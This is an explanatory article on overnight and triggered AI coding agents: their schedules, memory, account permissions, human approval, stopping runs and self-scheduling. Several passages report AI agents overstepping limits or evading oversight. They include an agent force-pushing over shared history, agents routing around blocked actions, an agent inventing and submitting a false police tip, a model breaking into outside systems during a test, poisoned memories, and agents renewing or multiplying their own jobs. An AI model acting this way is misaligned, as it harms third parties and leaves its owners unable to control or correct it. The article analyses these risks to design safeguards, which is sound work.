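| Late start | Can be several minutes late if set for exactly on the hour | Can be late, never early | Up to five minutes late for hourly jobs set on the hour, unless set to exact | Checks for due jobs every 60 seconds |
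| Missed run | Desktop tasks: one catch-up run, for misses in the last seven days | No published rule | Can recover missed runs later, unless set to skip them | One catch-up run, unless set to skip |
| Interrupted run | Marked as failed | No published rule | One retry for timed jobs, if the agent had not yet sent its result | Marked "unknown" and not repeated |

Late starts are partly deliberate. Many people schedule jobs for exactly nine o'clock, so the companies spread out the start times to avoid a surge. Anthropic recommends picking a time such as 9:07 instead. A delay of a few minutes rarely matters for a code review, but it could for a task that has to finish before a meeting.

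Missed runs matter more when the agent runs on the user's own machine. Claude Code's cloud tasks run even when the laptop is closed, but its desktop tasks run only while the app is open and the computer is awake. Anthropic warns that if the computer sleeps all day, a task set for 9 a.m. might run at 11 p.m. It suggests adding a rule to the task's instructions, such as telling the agent to skip a review after 5 p.m. and post a summary of what was missed.

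The desktop app makes only one catch-up run, however many runs it missed. After six days away, the programmer gets one review instead of six near-identical ones. But if the instruction says "review today's commits" (a *commit* is a saved change to the code), that run covers only one day and misses the other five. "Review everything since the last run" would cover all six, as long as the agent can find out when the last run was.

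Whether to catch up on a missed run depends on the job. A summary of the week's changes is still useful a day late, but a briefing for a nine o'clock meeting is useless by noon. Nous Research's Hermes Agent lets the user decide this for each job. Even with catch-up off, a job can run late by up to half the interval between runs, with a minimum allowance of two minutes and a maximum of two hours. A daily nine o'clock job could run at 10:30, for example, but not at noon. Hermes also records the runs it skips, which explains gaps in the history.

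An interrupted run is harder to handle, because the agent may already have done part of its work. Hermes Agent does not rerun a job when it cannot determine how far the agent got. It retries automatically only if the network failed before the first call to the model, since the agent cannot have changed anything by then. These retries happen after 5, 15 and 30 minutes.

OpenClaw's approach is riskier. If a restart interrupts a timed job before the agent has sent its result, OpenClaw starts the job once more and asks the agent to work out what it had already done. Unlike older schedulers, an agent can look for a half-finished branch and continue from there. But OpenClaw doesn't guarantee that each action happens exactly once, and it doesn't retry event-triggered runs. For a draft fix, the worst outcome is probably a duplicate draft, but I would not rely on the same approach for the shop's refunds.

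### What carries over between runs

The agent can start each run from scratch, with notes from earlier runs, or by continuing an earlier conversation. Suppose the agent responds to Monday's alert by proposing a longer database timeout for the checkout. The engineer rejects the draft because the database is faulty and a longer wait would only hide the problem. The alert fires again on Tuesday night.

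A run may start with **nothing** from earlier sessions. Claude Code's cloud tasks normally open a new session each time, and Hermes Agent does the same by default. On Tuesday the agent may well propose the longer timeout again unless it finds the rejected draft in the repository, where the engineer may have written why she turned it down. A new session can still use the drafts, labels and messages that earlier runs left behind, but somebody has to tell it to look. In return, Monday's misunderstandings don't carry over unless the agent wrote them down. Anyone investigating a bad run also has less to reconstruct: mainly the instruction, the payload and the state of the code and tools that night.

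**Notes.** Cursor gives each automation a memory, by default a file called `MEMORIES.md`, which the agent can read and change during any run. If the agent learns of Monday's rejection, it might write "do not lengthen the timeout, check the database". Hermes Agent has a simpler option that adds a job's last report to its next run. Nous Research gives the example of a job that looks for new research papers every six hours and would otherwise report the same ones each time.

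Notes can also be wrong or become outdated. If the engineers replace the database on Wednesday, Thursday's agent will follow the note to the wrong place. Cursor warns that an automation which reads untrusted material may save misleading or malicious memories that affect later runs. The owner can view and edit the file, but he has to know that it matters. If he corrects only the saved instruction, he may still get the old behaviour, because the agent is also following a note that an earlier run wrote.

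**A continuing conversation.** OpenClaw lets a job return to the same named session on every run, and suggests this for work such as daily team updates that build on earlier ones. The agent would then have Monday's whole exchange in its context, including any reasons the engineer gave, which a note might have left out.

But a conversation also brings in material unrelated to the job. In one Slack setting for Hermes Agent, a job's reports and people's replies share a single conversation with everything else in the channel, including other jobs' reports. If someone there writes "let's leave the vouchers alone until Friday", meaning the marketing campaign, the agent investigating Tuesday's alert may take it as a reason not to touch the voucher code. OpenClaw has a more limited option in which each run starts separately, reads a few recent messages from the chat where the user created the job,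 and posts its answer there. The agent then sees less unrelated material, but it may propose the longer timeout again if Monday's rejection is no longer among the recent messages.

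## Whose identity and permission a triggered run uses

When the shop's agent opens its draft fix at 3:20 a.m., GitHub has to list an account as the author, and that account needs permission to change the code. The agent can use the account of the person who set it up or a *service account*, which belongs to a team or a program instead of a person. The choice determines whose name goes on the work, who pays for it and what the agent can access.

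### Personal accounts and service accounts

Each scheduled task in Claude Code belongs to one person and uses that person's account, and teammates cannot share it. According to Anthropic, the task's commits and pull requests carry the owner's GitHub name, and its Slack messages come from the owner's Slack account. An engineer who looks at the draft in the morning will see the programmer's name on a proposal made at 3:20, when he was asleep. The branch name may suggest that Claude Code made it, because Claude Code starts the name with `claude/` unless the instruction names another branch.

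The agent uses the programmer's name and access. GitHub can protect a branch so that only certain people may push changes to it. When the agent runs on Anthropic's cloud, GitHub checks the access the programmer connected, so the agent can bypass the protection if the programmer can.

Claude Code also attaches every *connector* on the programmer's account by default. A connector lets the agent read from and write to an outside service such as Slack or an issue tracker. A task meant only to investigate failed checkouts can post messages and edit tickets unless he removes those connectors. The default makes a 3 a.m. run less likely to fail for lack of a tool, but he probably connected those services for daytime work, when he could see what the agent was doing with them.

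The runs draw on his subscription just as his own sessions do. If he uses up his allowance on a busy afternoon and the shop has not turned on paid extra usage, Claude Code rejects further runs until the allowance resets, and that night's alerts may go uninvestigated.

Cursor's "Run as" setting offers both kinds of account. The creator can choose "Me", but only a team administrator can choose "Service account". Cursor then creates a separate service account for that automation. Some older automations share one service account until someone next saves them, and archiving that account would stop all of them.

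| | Claude Code | Cursor, "Me" | Cursor, "Service account" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of pull requests | The owner | The owner | `cursor` |
| Author of GitHub comments | The owner | `cursor` | `cursor` |
| Sender of Slack messages | The owner | The Cursor bot | The Cursor bot |
| Source of access | The owner's connected accounts | The owner's login | The automation's own account |
| Who pays | The owner | The owner | The team |

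With "Me", Cursor uses the owner's access but not always the owner's name. If the owner allows the agent to approve pull requests, those approvals also come from `cursor`. One automation could therefore open a pull request as the programmer and another could approve it as `cursor`. GitHub would show two accounts, as if a person had written the change and something else had checked it, even though agents had done both.

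When a team switches an automation to a service account, it stops running under the programmer's login. Somebody then has to generate a new key for any webhook and reconfigure the tools that relied on their personal credentials. This is tedious, but it makes the team decide which tools the automation needs.

A service account also makes actions harder to trace, because a pull request from `cursor` doesn't show who wrote the instruction. On Cursor's Enterprise plan, a team can still find that person by taking the extra step of checking an audit log, which records the creation, editing and deletion of shared automations but not private ones.

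With either kind of account, the person whose access a run uses may not have written its instruction. Cursor lets an automation's creator allow teammates to edit it, and an administrator can later move it to a service account. Until then, teammates can apparently edit an automation that still runs on its creator's login. If so, one of them could add "and merge the fix" to the programmer's instruction, and the next run would try to merge it using his access.

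### Assigning a task and consenting to a step

An account determines what the agent can do, but it doesn't show that the owner agreed to a particular step. Under Anthropic's rule for instructions that a trigger fires, the saved text sets Claude's task but cannot count as the owner's consent to any step.

During the run, the owner may be absent, may not know what the agent has found, and may no longer want the work done. The owner may not have chosen the task's wording either, because Claude Code can write and save a task after a conversation about it.

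Suppose the programmer saves the instruction "keep the voucher branch tidy". One night the agent finds a confusing series of commits there and *force-pushes*, which replaces the branch's shared history with the agent's own version and can destroy a colleague's work. The programmer did ask the agent to tidy the branch, but he may never have thought about it replacing the history to do so.

Even when a user is present, Anthropic distinguishes between asking for a task and authorizing a particular action. Asking Claude to "clean up the repo" does not authorize a force-push, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does, because the message describes that exact action.

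Suppose the saved instruction is "force-push the voucher branch every night at two". If the programmer typed that during a session, it would be specific enough to count as consent. The rule for fired instructions rightly doesn't count it, because he knew what was on the branch when he wrote the instruction, but by Thursday a colleague may have added a day's work that he has never seen.

Lecture slides from UT Austin set a similar standard for approvals. According to the slides, "Approve deployment" is too vague, because an approval should cover the exact effect that the person evaluated. In their example, a request about a quiz specifies the student, the opening and closing times, a digital fingerprint of the questions, and the condition that there have been no attempts so far. The system rejects the approval if the details change or someone tries to use it twice. Few saved instructions could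 meet this standard, because the owner writes them before the agent has worked out what to do.

Under this rule, an agent can still work when nobody is available to approve its actions, because the owner can give permission in advance through settings. He chooses the repositories, the connectors and the network access, and he can add rules that allow particular commands. These settings count as permission, although the instruction, also written in advance, does not. A rule allowing a command names what it permits, and the person who adds it knows that he is giving permission, whereas an instruction usually describes a result and leaves the agent to find the means.

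OpenClaw's *Approvals* describes a more exact kind of advance consent. When an automation requests approval to run a command and the owner answers "allow always", OpenClaw records a grant for that exact command, and later runs of the same automation can use it without new approval. This is *standing authority*, permission that someone gives once for a class of later actions. The owner can see how often the agent has used the grant, set an expiry date for it or revoke it. Editing the automation also cancels the grant. The owner sees the actual command before answering, so this is closer to consent than a sentence the owner wrote before the first run.

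It can still be hard to tell whether an approval covers a given step. Anthropic built software to screen Claude's riskier actions. Its article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in most of the missed cases the company examined, the software detected the danger but wrongly treated a real approval as covering the action.

### Authority captured at creation

Claude Code's tasks and Cursor's "Me" setting use whatever access the owner has at the time of the run. For connected tools, OpenClaw instead records a tool's authority when someone creates or reauthorizes an automation, then checks it against current policy on every run, according to the notes for its August 2026 release.

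OpenClaw's *Native Codex plugins* sets out the method for automations that reach apps, such as a calendar, through OpenAI's Codex. It has three steps:

1. When the owner creates an automation during a Codex conversation, OpenClaw stores a list of the apps that conversation can use and the limits on what each may do without approval. It ties the list to the owner's account.
2. When a run starts, OpenClaw looks up which apps are available and what the current policy allows.
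3. The run may use only what appears in both.

In the notation of sets:

*permission during the run = permission at creation ∩ permission now*

The stored list therefore limits what an automation can access. An automation from October cannot use a payment app that the owner connects in November, and it loses access to the calendar if the owner disconnects it. If an action requires approval under either the old or the current settings, OpenClaw declines it because nobody is there to approve it.

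If the owner has revoked access to an app or changed accounts, the run stops before using any app and reports how to restore access. OpenClaw doesn't look for another login that might work. The permission also stays with the same account if OpenClaw switches to a backup model.

The full method covers only apps that an automation reaches through Codex, though the release notes make it sound broader. For other tools, access depends on who creates the job. An agent that creates a job can give it only the tools available in the current conversation, and cannot extend the list afterwards. But when a human operator creates a job without listing any tools, OpenClaw stores an unrestricted policy. As with Claude Code's connectors, accepting the default gives the agent more access than most tasks need.

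The ceiling also restricts the tools, not the task. Ordinary edits leave the captured authority in place, so somebody could change "summarise tomorrow's meetings" to "cancel tomorrow's meetings" and the automation would keep its calendar access. The new task would fail only if the stored limits or the current policy didn't allow deleting events. OpenClaw's grants for exact commands are stricter, because any edit cancels them. That is safer, but fixing a spelling mistake in the instruction means approving the command again.

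When someone starts an automation by hand, OpenClaw checks that the person is allowed to start it, then runs it with the same authority as a scheduled run. An administrator can therefore test a colleague's automation without giving it administrator powers.

### Three designs and one change of job

These products suggest three basic designs, although a single automation can mix them.

**Permission fixed at creation.** The automation keeps the permissions it had when it was created. For example, a key that someone copies into its settings works until somebody cancels it, whatever happens to the person who put it there. The owner can predict what the automation will be able to do, but removing the owner's access doesn't remove the automation's.

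When a triggered run inherits its owner's permissions live, it gets the access the owner has at that moment. If a company removes someone's access, their automations lose it too, even the ones nobody remembers. Likewise, when someone gains access through a promotion, so does every automation they have set up.

**Some designs check permission again at each action.** Under *GAP* (2026), a proposed internet standard, an operator grants an agent certain powers under certain conditions, and the system checks every action against a grant that is still active. It also keeps a receipt of each decision to allow, refuse or defer. OpenClaw does something similar when an administrator asks an agent in chat to change an automation. Each change needs a single-use permission that expires after 60 seconds, according to OpenClaw's *Manage automations*. If the request came through a messaging channel from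 someone on the list of owners, OpenClaw checks the list again just before it saves the change.

Suppose the programmer set up the alert task in October, when he could change the shop's code and read the checkout logs, which contain customers' addresses. In November he moves to the payments team. The shop removes his access to the logs and lets him issue refunds. At 3:07 a.m. on 4 December an alert starts a run. At 3:11, while the agent is still working, a routine clean-up of old permissions removes his right to change the code.

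The table assumes that in the first design the agent has its own keys, which still work, and that in the second the software looks up the owner's access once, when the run starts. The last row shows the combination OpenClaw uses for Codex apps, with the same single lookup.

| Design | Read the logs (lost in November) | Issue a refund (gained in November) | Save the fix (lost at 3:11) |
|---|---|---|---|
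| Fixed at creation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inherited live | No | Yes | Yes |
| Checked at each action | No | Only if someone granted it to this task | No |
| Ceiling at creation, checked at each run | No | No | Yes |

The first design has the most serious failure. The shop decided in November that the programmer should no longer see customers' addresses, but his agent is still reading them in December.

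Live inheritance prevents that but lets an agent he set up to investigate faults pay out money. Claude Code partly limits this risk by attaching only the connectors that exist when he creates the task. But if he already had a payment connector in October, perhaps for looking up orders, it would presumably gain the power to issue refunds when his account did. A simple remedy is to cap the agent's permissions at those he had when he created the task, since nobody considered refunds then.

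Only a check at each action catches the change at 3:11. The outside service often makes this check itself, and GitHub would probably reject the push regardless of what the agent's software had found at 3:07. OpenClaw lets a run finish under the configuration it started with, but ends the run if someone revokes its authority. If every action must be checked, the agent can do nothing while the checking system is down, and a run may stop with its work half done. The check is also only as precise as the grant it enforces, so a grant that covers "refunds" allows every refund, including a mistaken one.

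A sensible design for the alert task would cap permissions when the task is created and check them again before each change to the code. Reading the code is less risky, so one check per run is probably enough.

None of these designs can take account of why the programmer's access changed. The shop removed his access to the logs because he had moved to another team, but it still wanted someone to investigate failed checkouts. Under three of the four designs, the agent now has to investigate without the logs. A service account with permission to read them would have kept its access when he moved, but an administrator would first have had to decide that an agent should see customers' addresses.

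## Review, approval and stopping when nobody is watching

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but the support lead may also want to review its actions before it takes them. A customer who writes at 3 a.m. would then get no refund until the lead starts work, but without that review, the lead would learn of the agent's mistakes only after it had made them.

### Notify, question and review

Chase uses an email assistant to illustrate the three ways an ambient agent can involve a person. The assistant can *notify* the user of a contract only they can sign, *question* them about whether they want to go to a conference, or submit a draft email for *review*. The user can then approve the draft, edit it or send it back with requested changes.

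At the shop, the agent might notify the lead that a customer is threatening to sue, ask her whether a chipped glaze counts as damage, and submit every refund over $20 for review. Questions are the least reliable of the three, because the agent has to recognise that it doesn't know something. An agent that has confidently misread "small" won't ask what it means. Chase suggests building the review of dangerous actions into the software, so that it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

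LangChain first sent these requests through Slack, where its staff already worked, but unanswered messages piled up and were easy to lose. It then built an "Agent Inbox", part email inbox and part support-ticket system, which lists every open exchange between a user and their agents. At its launch in January 2025, the inbox sorted requests only by time and served one person. If the shop gets 50 complaints overnight and each refund takes the lead a minute, she finishes at 9:50, and an urgent request could be anywhere in the list.

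### The cost of waiting

LangChain's software saves the agent's state after each action, so the agent can stop at 3:05 and resume when an answer comes. But circumstances can change while it waits. If the customer with the cracked mug hears nothing, he might ask his card company at eight o'clock to reverse the payment. If the lead then approves the refund at nine, the customer may get his money back twice. An agent that has waited six hours should therefore check the order again before it issues the refund.

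Waiting for approval does more harm when something is broken. If the programmer's alert agent finds the faulty voucher code at 3:20 a.m. but needs approval to switch vouchers off, customers can't check out until somebody wakes up. The shop could have the agent phone the on-call engineer, but that would wake her, which the automation was supposed to avoid.

An agent that doesn't wait for approval can repeat a mistake many times before anyone sees it. One wrong $18 refund hardly matters, but if the agent wrongly decides that late parcels also qualify, and 40 customers complain about them before nine, the shop pays out $720.

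Human approval stops an errant email only if the person reads the draft and spots what is wrong with it. Someone with 50 requests to clear before a meeting may not do that, so Chase's claim that with human approval "you can be sure that no errant email will get sent" is too strong.

### How often people check

Claude Code's users approved 93% of the permission requests they saw, according to Anthropic's 2026 article on how it built auto mode. It's impossible to tell from this figure alone whether most of those requests were fine or people had stopped reading them.

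Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users let Claude Code work without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when it went wrong.

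That is a reasonable trade for someone at a desk, but it doesn't work at 3 a.m., when nobody is there to step in. A programmer who automatically approves everything during the day may set up a night-time task the same way, without noticing that he can no longer interrupt it. These figures don't show how often owners later read what an overnight run did, which would be more useful to know here.

### A second model as the reviewer

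Anthropic's cloud tasks have an intermediate design. A new run normally starts in auto mode, in which a second model, the *classifier*, allows or blocks actions that would otherwise need the owner's approval, so the alert agent can get a decision at 3:15 without waking anyone.

The classifier removes the delay but doesn't let the owner see the action beforehand. It can also block a harmless command or allow a damaging one. It suits actions that are usually safe and easy to reverse, where a wrong decision does little harm. For a large refund, the shop would do better to make the customer wait for the owner's approval.

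According to Anthropic's guide, a scheduled run in Claude Code can still stop and wait for a person. The owner can write an "ask" rule for certain actions, and a run that tries one of them waits for an answer even in auto mode. After a single blocked action, the agent carries on and may look for another way to do the job, such as reading a different log or trying to get around the restriction. Once the blocks reach a set threshold, Claude Code puts a permission request in the session and waits until someone opens the run and answers.

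If an organisation has turned auto mode off, or the model doesn't support it, the run keeps the permission mode it launched in. In "Accept edits" mode, Claude can usually publish a new private web page without asking if a timer started the task, but it asks first if an alert or a GitHub event did. This is probably because an outside sender may have influenced what the page contains.

### What "succeeded" means

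When nobody has approved an agent's steps, its owner depends on the record of the run. In Claude Code, "Succeeded" means only that the session ended without a reported failure, so a run that refunds the wrong customer can still be marked "Succeeded".

The owner can also ask Claude about a task's history, as in Anthropic's example, "why did my nightly review do nothing this morning?" Claude reads the log and explains any tool errors or refused permissions. This is quicker than reading a transcript, but the owner has to suspect a problem first. People are much less likely to notice one extra refund among 50 than a missing report, and the run's status won't show the extra refund.

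A better check would use a record that the agent didn't produce. Each morning the lead could compare the payment company's list of refunds with the complaints in the inbox. That would catch a refund to the wrong customer, whatever the agent had reported.

### Pausing, cancelling, deleting and undoing

Suppose the shop uses Hermes Agent for refunds, with a job that works through the day's complaints at 3 a.m. One night the agent starts refunding late parcels. The lead happens to be awake, but by the time she opens her laptop, the agent has paid 12 refunds of $18 each and has 18 more to go. Nous Research's commands stop different things.

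| Command | Later scheduled runs | The run in progress | The 12 refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| `hermes cron pause` | Stop until she resumes the job | Continues | Stay paid |
| `hermes cron cancel` | Continue as planned | Stops at its next checkpoint | Stay paid |
| `hermes cron remove` | Stop permanently | Stops at its next checkpoint | Stay paid |

The "pause" command only prevents future runs, so the agent would go on to pay all 30 refunds, $540 in total. A broader command, `hermes pause`, holds back scheduled runs of every job, but it doesn't stop current runs either.

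If she cancels the run, the loss is $216, or a little more if the agent makes another payment before it reaches a checkpoint. But the job is still scheduled and will make the same mistake the next night. Removing the job stops both the current run and future ones, but the 12 customers still have the money. Nous Research says that cancelling "cannot undo side effects the run already performed".

Hermes Agent has no general command for undoing a run, and probably couldn't have one, because the effects are in other people's systems. The lead would have to ask the payment company to reverse each refund, or ask the customers to pay again. Neither would recall the emails telling customers that their money was on its way. The programmer's alert agent is easier to clean up after, because he can close a draft fix without changing the live shop.

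The lead also needs to know what the agent did before she can undo it, so deleting the job straight away may be a mistake. When a Hermes job removes itself, for example, its folder of saved output is deleted too. She would do better to cancel the run, pause the job and review the record before deleting anything. If she later wants the job back, she should correct the instruction before resuming it, because a job that missed its scheduled time while paused normally starts a catch-up run almost as soon as it is resumed.

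The shop could make mistakes easier to reverse by delaying the payments. If the refund tool held every refund until ten in the morning, the lead could check the list at nine and cancel the refunds for late parcels. Customers would wait about as long as they would for approval, but she would only have to act on the mistakes. If she were ill that day, the shop would still pay every refund, including any mistaken ones.

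### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on Saturday 18 July 2026, an Anthropic agent sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder, and nobody at Anthropic noticed for 72 days.

The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about a murder and had a form for tips. The agent wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the site gave no description of the killer. It asked the police to get in touch, left the name and contact fields empty, and submitted the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its instructions had ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not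 rule out form submissions".

This case is relevant because an agent acted on the outside world and nobody reviewed the action until much later. The published accounts describe the run as part of an automated test but don't report what started it, so it isn't evidence that timers or triggers make agents less safe.

According to the police department's timeline in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October (8 October in Anthropic's own report). The department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

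Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the cases it covers, including this one, as having had "minimal real-world impact". That seems right for the tip, but only because it was marked as spam on the police website. If it had got through, detectives could have spent time on it, and they would have had no way to find out who sent it because the form had no name on it.

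A status like Claude Code's would probably not have helped. The agent did as it was told, inventing a task and performing it, so the session may well have ended normally. Requiring approval to submit forms would have caught the tip, but somebody would have had to think of forms beforehand and, judging by the list of forbidden actions, nobody had.

After finding the tip, Anthropic shut down the testing process, added a check for future tests and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. These steps prevent more tips but did not withdraw the first one, which was still in the police website's records in October.

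Anthropic had missed a more serious incident in January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases in the summer but missed a set that included this one. Staff found that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator.

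Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. A person who spent a minute on each of these and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read them all, so a company with this many transcripts has little choice but to use a model for most of the reading.

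The wider search found no further incidents as serious as the break-ins. Anthropic published that result on 9 September, 19 days before it found the Philadelphia tip. The search may not have included the transcript containing the tip, or the reviewing model may have passed over it because the model was looking for break-ins rather than submissions to public forms.

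## Agents that schedule their own future runs

Cancelling a run may not end the work, because the agent may already have scheduled another. Users often want the agent to do this. For example, a refund agent might schedule a run for Friday to check for a customer's photograph of his mug. But an agent that can schedule its own runs may also be able to create jobs that nobody asked for, and some of those jobs may create more.

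### Four separate powers

Products often put self-scheduling into a single tool, although it combines four powers that a user may not want to grant together.

| Power | Example at the shop | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing when to continue a task | Look at the test results again in five minutes | Checking far too often, or giving up too soon |
| Creating a one-off later run | Look for the photograph on Friday | Running after the customer has dropped the complaint |
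| Creating a recurring job | Look for new photographs every morning | Continuing when there is nothing left to look for |
| Editing or deleting other jobs | Merge two overlapping code reviews | Deleting the task that responds to failed checkouts |

An agent that only chooses when to continue doesn't change the number of scheduled jobs. Creating jobs increases that number, and editing or deleting them lets the agent interfere with work unrelated to its own task.

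It is hard to forbid recurring runs while allowing one-off runs, because each one-off run can schedule the next. Docker's *Scheduler Tool*, a guide to the scheduling tools in Docker's agent software, sets a one-minute minimum for recurring schedules. Without this limit, someone who types `every:1s` instead of `every:1h` would start 3,600 times as many runs as intended. One-off schedules have no minimum "since they fire once", but an agent could get around the limit by scheduling a new one-off run every ten seconds. Docker's schedules end with the session, so these runs would stop then too.

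### Claude Code's self-paced loop

Suppose the programmer has written a fix for the voucher code and is waiting for tests and a colleague's review. In Claude Code he types `/loop` followed by "watch the tests on my voucher fix and deal with review comments". He doesn't give an interval, so the agent chooses one.

The agent checks the tests, does whatever work it finds, and picks a delay of between one minute and one hour. It prints the delay and the reason for it. If the tests have nearly finished, it might wait two minutes, and if it is waiting only for the reviewer, it might wait 40. It then wakes in the same session and repeats these steps. Once the colleague has merged the fix, the agent can end the loop, which cancels any pending wake-up.

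If the agent finishes a round without rescheduling or stopping the loop, Claude Code schedules one fallback wake-up about 20 minutes later, according to Anthropic, and ends the loop if the agent again does neither. An agent that fails to reschedule therefore causes too few runs rather than too many. That is a sensible default for watching tests but would be a poor one for watching a live shop, where the programmer might not notice that the loop had ended.

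Users can mistakenly think they have stopped a loop. In a background session, pressing Esc while the agent is idle stops the loop, but pressing Ctrl+C twice only disconnects the user, and the next round still starts on schedule.

Loops expire after seven days, like Claude Code's other recurring session tasks. A programmer who leaves out the interval does not set how many times the loop runs in that week. Ignoring the time the work takes, the loop would run 168 times if it always waited an hour and 10,080 times if it always waited a minute.

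Hermes Agent's software, not the model, sets the delay between runs. According to Nous Research's *Recurring Loops (/loop)*, the software compares each reply with the previous one. While the replies stay the same, the wait doubles from one minute to two, four and eight, up to a maximum of 15. When a reply differs, the wait returns to one minute. The comparison ignores timestamps but apparently not differences in wording, so an agent that reports "still waiting" and then "no change yet" may keep running every minute.

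The agent can end a Hermes loop by writing a set marker on the last line of its reply. The user can also limit the number of wake-ups, or have another model judge after each one whether a condition has been met. If none of these ends the loop, Hermes pauses it after 100 wake-ups by default. If the replies are identical, the 99 waits between wake-ups add up to 24 hours (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 minutes, then 95 waits of 15 minutes). If the replies always differ, the loop reaches the limit in 99 minutes, plus the time the work takes.

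In OpenClaw, the user sets the shortest and longest wait between runs of a recurring job, and the agent can propose a time for the next run. If the agent asks for five minutes and the minimum is 15, OpenClaw silently changes the wait to 15. A proposal affects only the job that is running, and OpenClaw ignores it if the run fails. If the agent proposes nothing, the job continues on its normal schedule until someone disables or removes it, unlike in Claude Code, where the job stops.

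### Creating and managing other jobs

A Claude Code session can hold up to 50 scheduled tasks, and the agent has tools to create, list and delete them. These tasks fire only while the session is running, and they are separate from the cloud tasks that respond to the shop's alerts. Users can turn the scheduler off.

Hermes Agent can manage scheduled jobs when a person asks it to in chat, but by default it withholds the job-management tool from scheduled runs to prevent what Nous Research calls "runaway scheduling loops". A user can change one setting to let scheduled runs create follow-ups, change their own timing, or act as a "cron librarian" that adds, changes and removes jobs across the whole list. The agent still cannot switch a job to a model of its own choosing, which might cost more.

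Jobs that a Hermes run creates go into the same list as the user's own, with no special ownership. The user can delete them, but may find it hard to tell later which ones the agent added. Nous Research recommends telling the agent to look for an existing job and update it before creating a new one, but the agent may not do this every time.

OpenClaw has a narrower permission called "self-cleanup". A run with this permission can see and remove only its own job in the list, according to OpenClaw. It suits an instruction such as "tell me when the parcel arrives, then stop". A run can also rewrite its job's "scratch", private notes that later runs receive, without gaining access to other jobs, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*. So an agent that cannot change its saved instruction can still change part of what its next run reads.

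| | Claude Code session tasks | OpenClaw run with self-cleanup | Hermes scheduled run, by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose its own next time | Yes, in a self-paced loop | Only if the job allows pacing | No |
| Create other jobs | Yes, up to 50 in the session | No | No |
| Delete other jobs | Yes, in the session | No, only its own | No |

When a user keeps asking for the same thing in an OpenClaw conversation, the agent offers to schedule it. It describes the schedule in plain words, such as "every weekday at 07:00", and waits for the user to confirm. It then creates the job, runs it once as a test, and removes it if the test fails. These steps are guidance for the model, which is weaker than a rule in the software. OpenClaw can enforce approval itself for a job that keeps a command running permanently and reacts to its output. If the user has chosen to be asked about every command, OpenClaw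 won't save such a job until the user approves it.

When an agent tries to create a job during a 3 a.m. run, nobody may be available to approve it, so the software needs a rule for whether the job starts paused or active. Hermes allows new jobs to start paused, with a note that they are awaiting approval. OpenClaw creates its confirmed jobs active, on the grounds that a disabled job waiting for an answer is "invisible to every guard" and will never run or report why. The better choice depends on what the job can do. If the refund agent creates a job that pays customers, starting it paused is safer, because a forgotten paused job only delays some refunds, while a forgotten active one could pay the wrong people. A job that only reminds the lead about a photograph can start immediately.

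### How runs multiply

Let *m* be the average number of further runs that each run creates, whether the agent schedules them on purpose or sets them off by accident. If *m* stays constant, one initial run leads to an expected *m* runs in the next generation, *m*² in the one after that, and *m*ⁿ in generation *n*.

The expected total, including the initial run, is

*S* = 1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + …

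Multiplying *S* by *m* gives the same series without its first term, so *mS* = *S* − 1. When *m* is below 1, *S* is therefore 1/(1 − *m*). When *m* is 1 or more, the series has no finite sum.

| *m* | Expected runs in generation 10 | Expected runs in generation 50 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | Almost none | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 117 | No limit |

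The total number of runs is very sensitive to *m* when *m* is near 1. At 0.9 the total is 10, at 0.99 it is 100, and at 1.1 there are about 117 runs in generation 50 alone. A model slightly more likely to schedule follow-ups, or one more sentence about following up in the saved instruction, could move an agent from one of these values of *m* to the next.

The delay between generations determines how long people have to notice. If each run schedules its successors an hour ahead, generation 50 arrives in just over two days. With a week's delay, it takes almost a year.

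A short trial can also miss the problem. Suppose 45% of runs create nothing and 55% create two more, so that *m* is 1.1. About 82% of chains still die out on their own, because their first few runs happen to create too few new ones. (The probability *q* that a chain dies out satisfies *q* = 0.45 + 0.55*q*², whose smaller solution is 9/11.) In a test of five chains, there is about a 37% chance that all five end.

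Recurring jobs multiply faster because the parent keeps running. If every hourly job creates another hourly job each time it fires, one job becomes two after an hour, four after two hours and 32 after five. In the sixth hour, those 32 jobs would try to create 32 more, but Claude Code's limit of 50 would allow 18 and block 14. There would have been 63 runs by then, and the 50 jobs would together run 1,200 times a day.

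The limit has stopped the number of tasks from growing, but the existing tasks keep running, and the programmer can no longer add one of his own. A single Claude Code session would struggle to keep up, because it starts scheduled prompts only when it is idle. Fifty tasks an hour leave 72 seconds for each. If they take longer, the session falls behind, and a task that missed several scheduled runs while the session was busy runs only once. OpenClaw normally runs up to eight jobs at a time, or up to 16 if enough memory is free, which limits how fast a runaway schedule can run but doesn't end it.

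### When the agent can renew its own job

Recurring tasks in Claude Code expire after seven days, which is supposed to limit how long a forgotten loop can run. A task fires one last time and then deletes itself. Anthropic suggests that users who need a task for longer cancel and recreate it before it expires. The agent also has the tools to do this, so it could keep a loop running past the limit.

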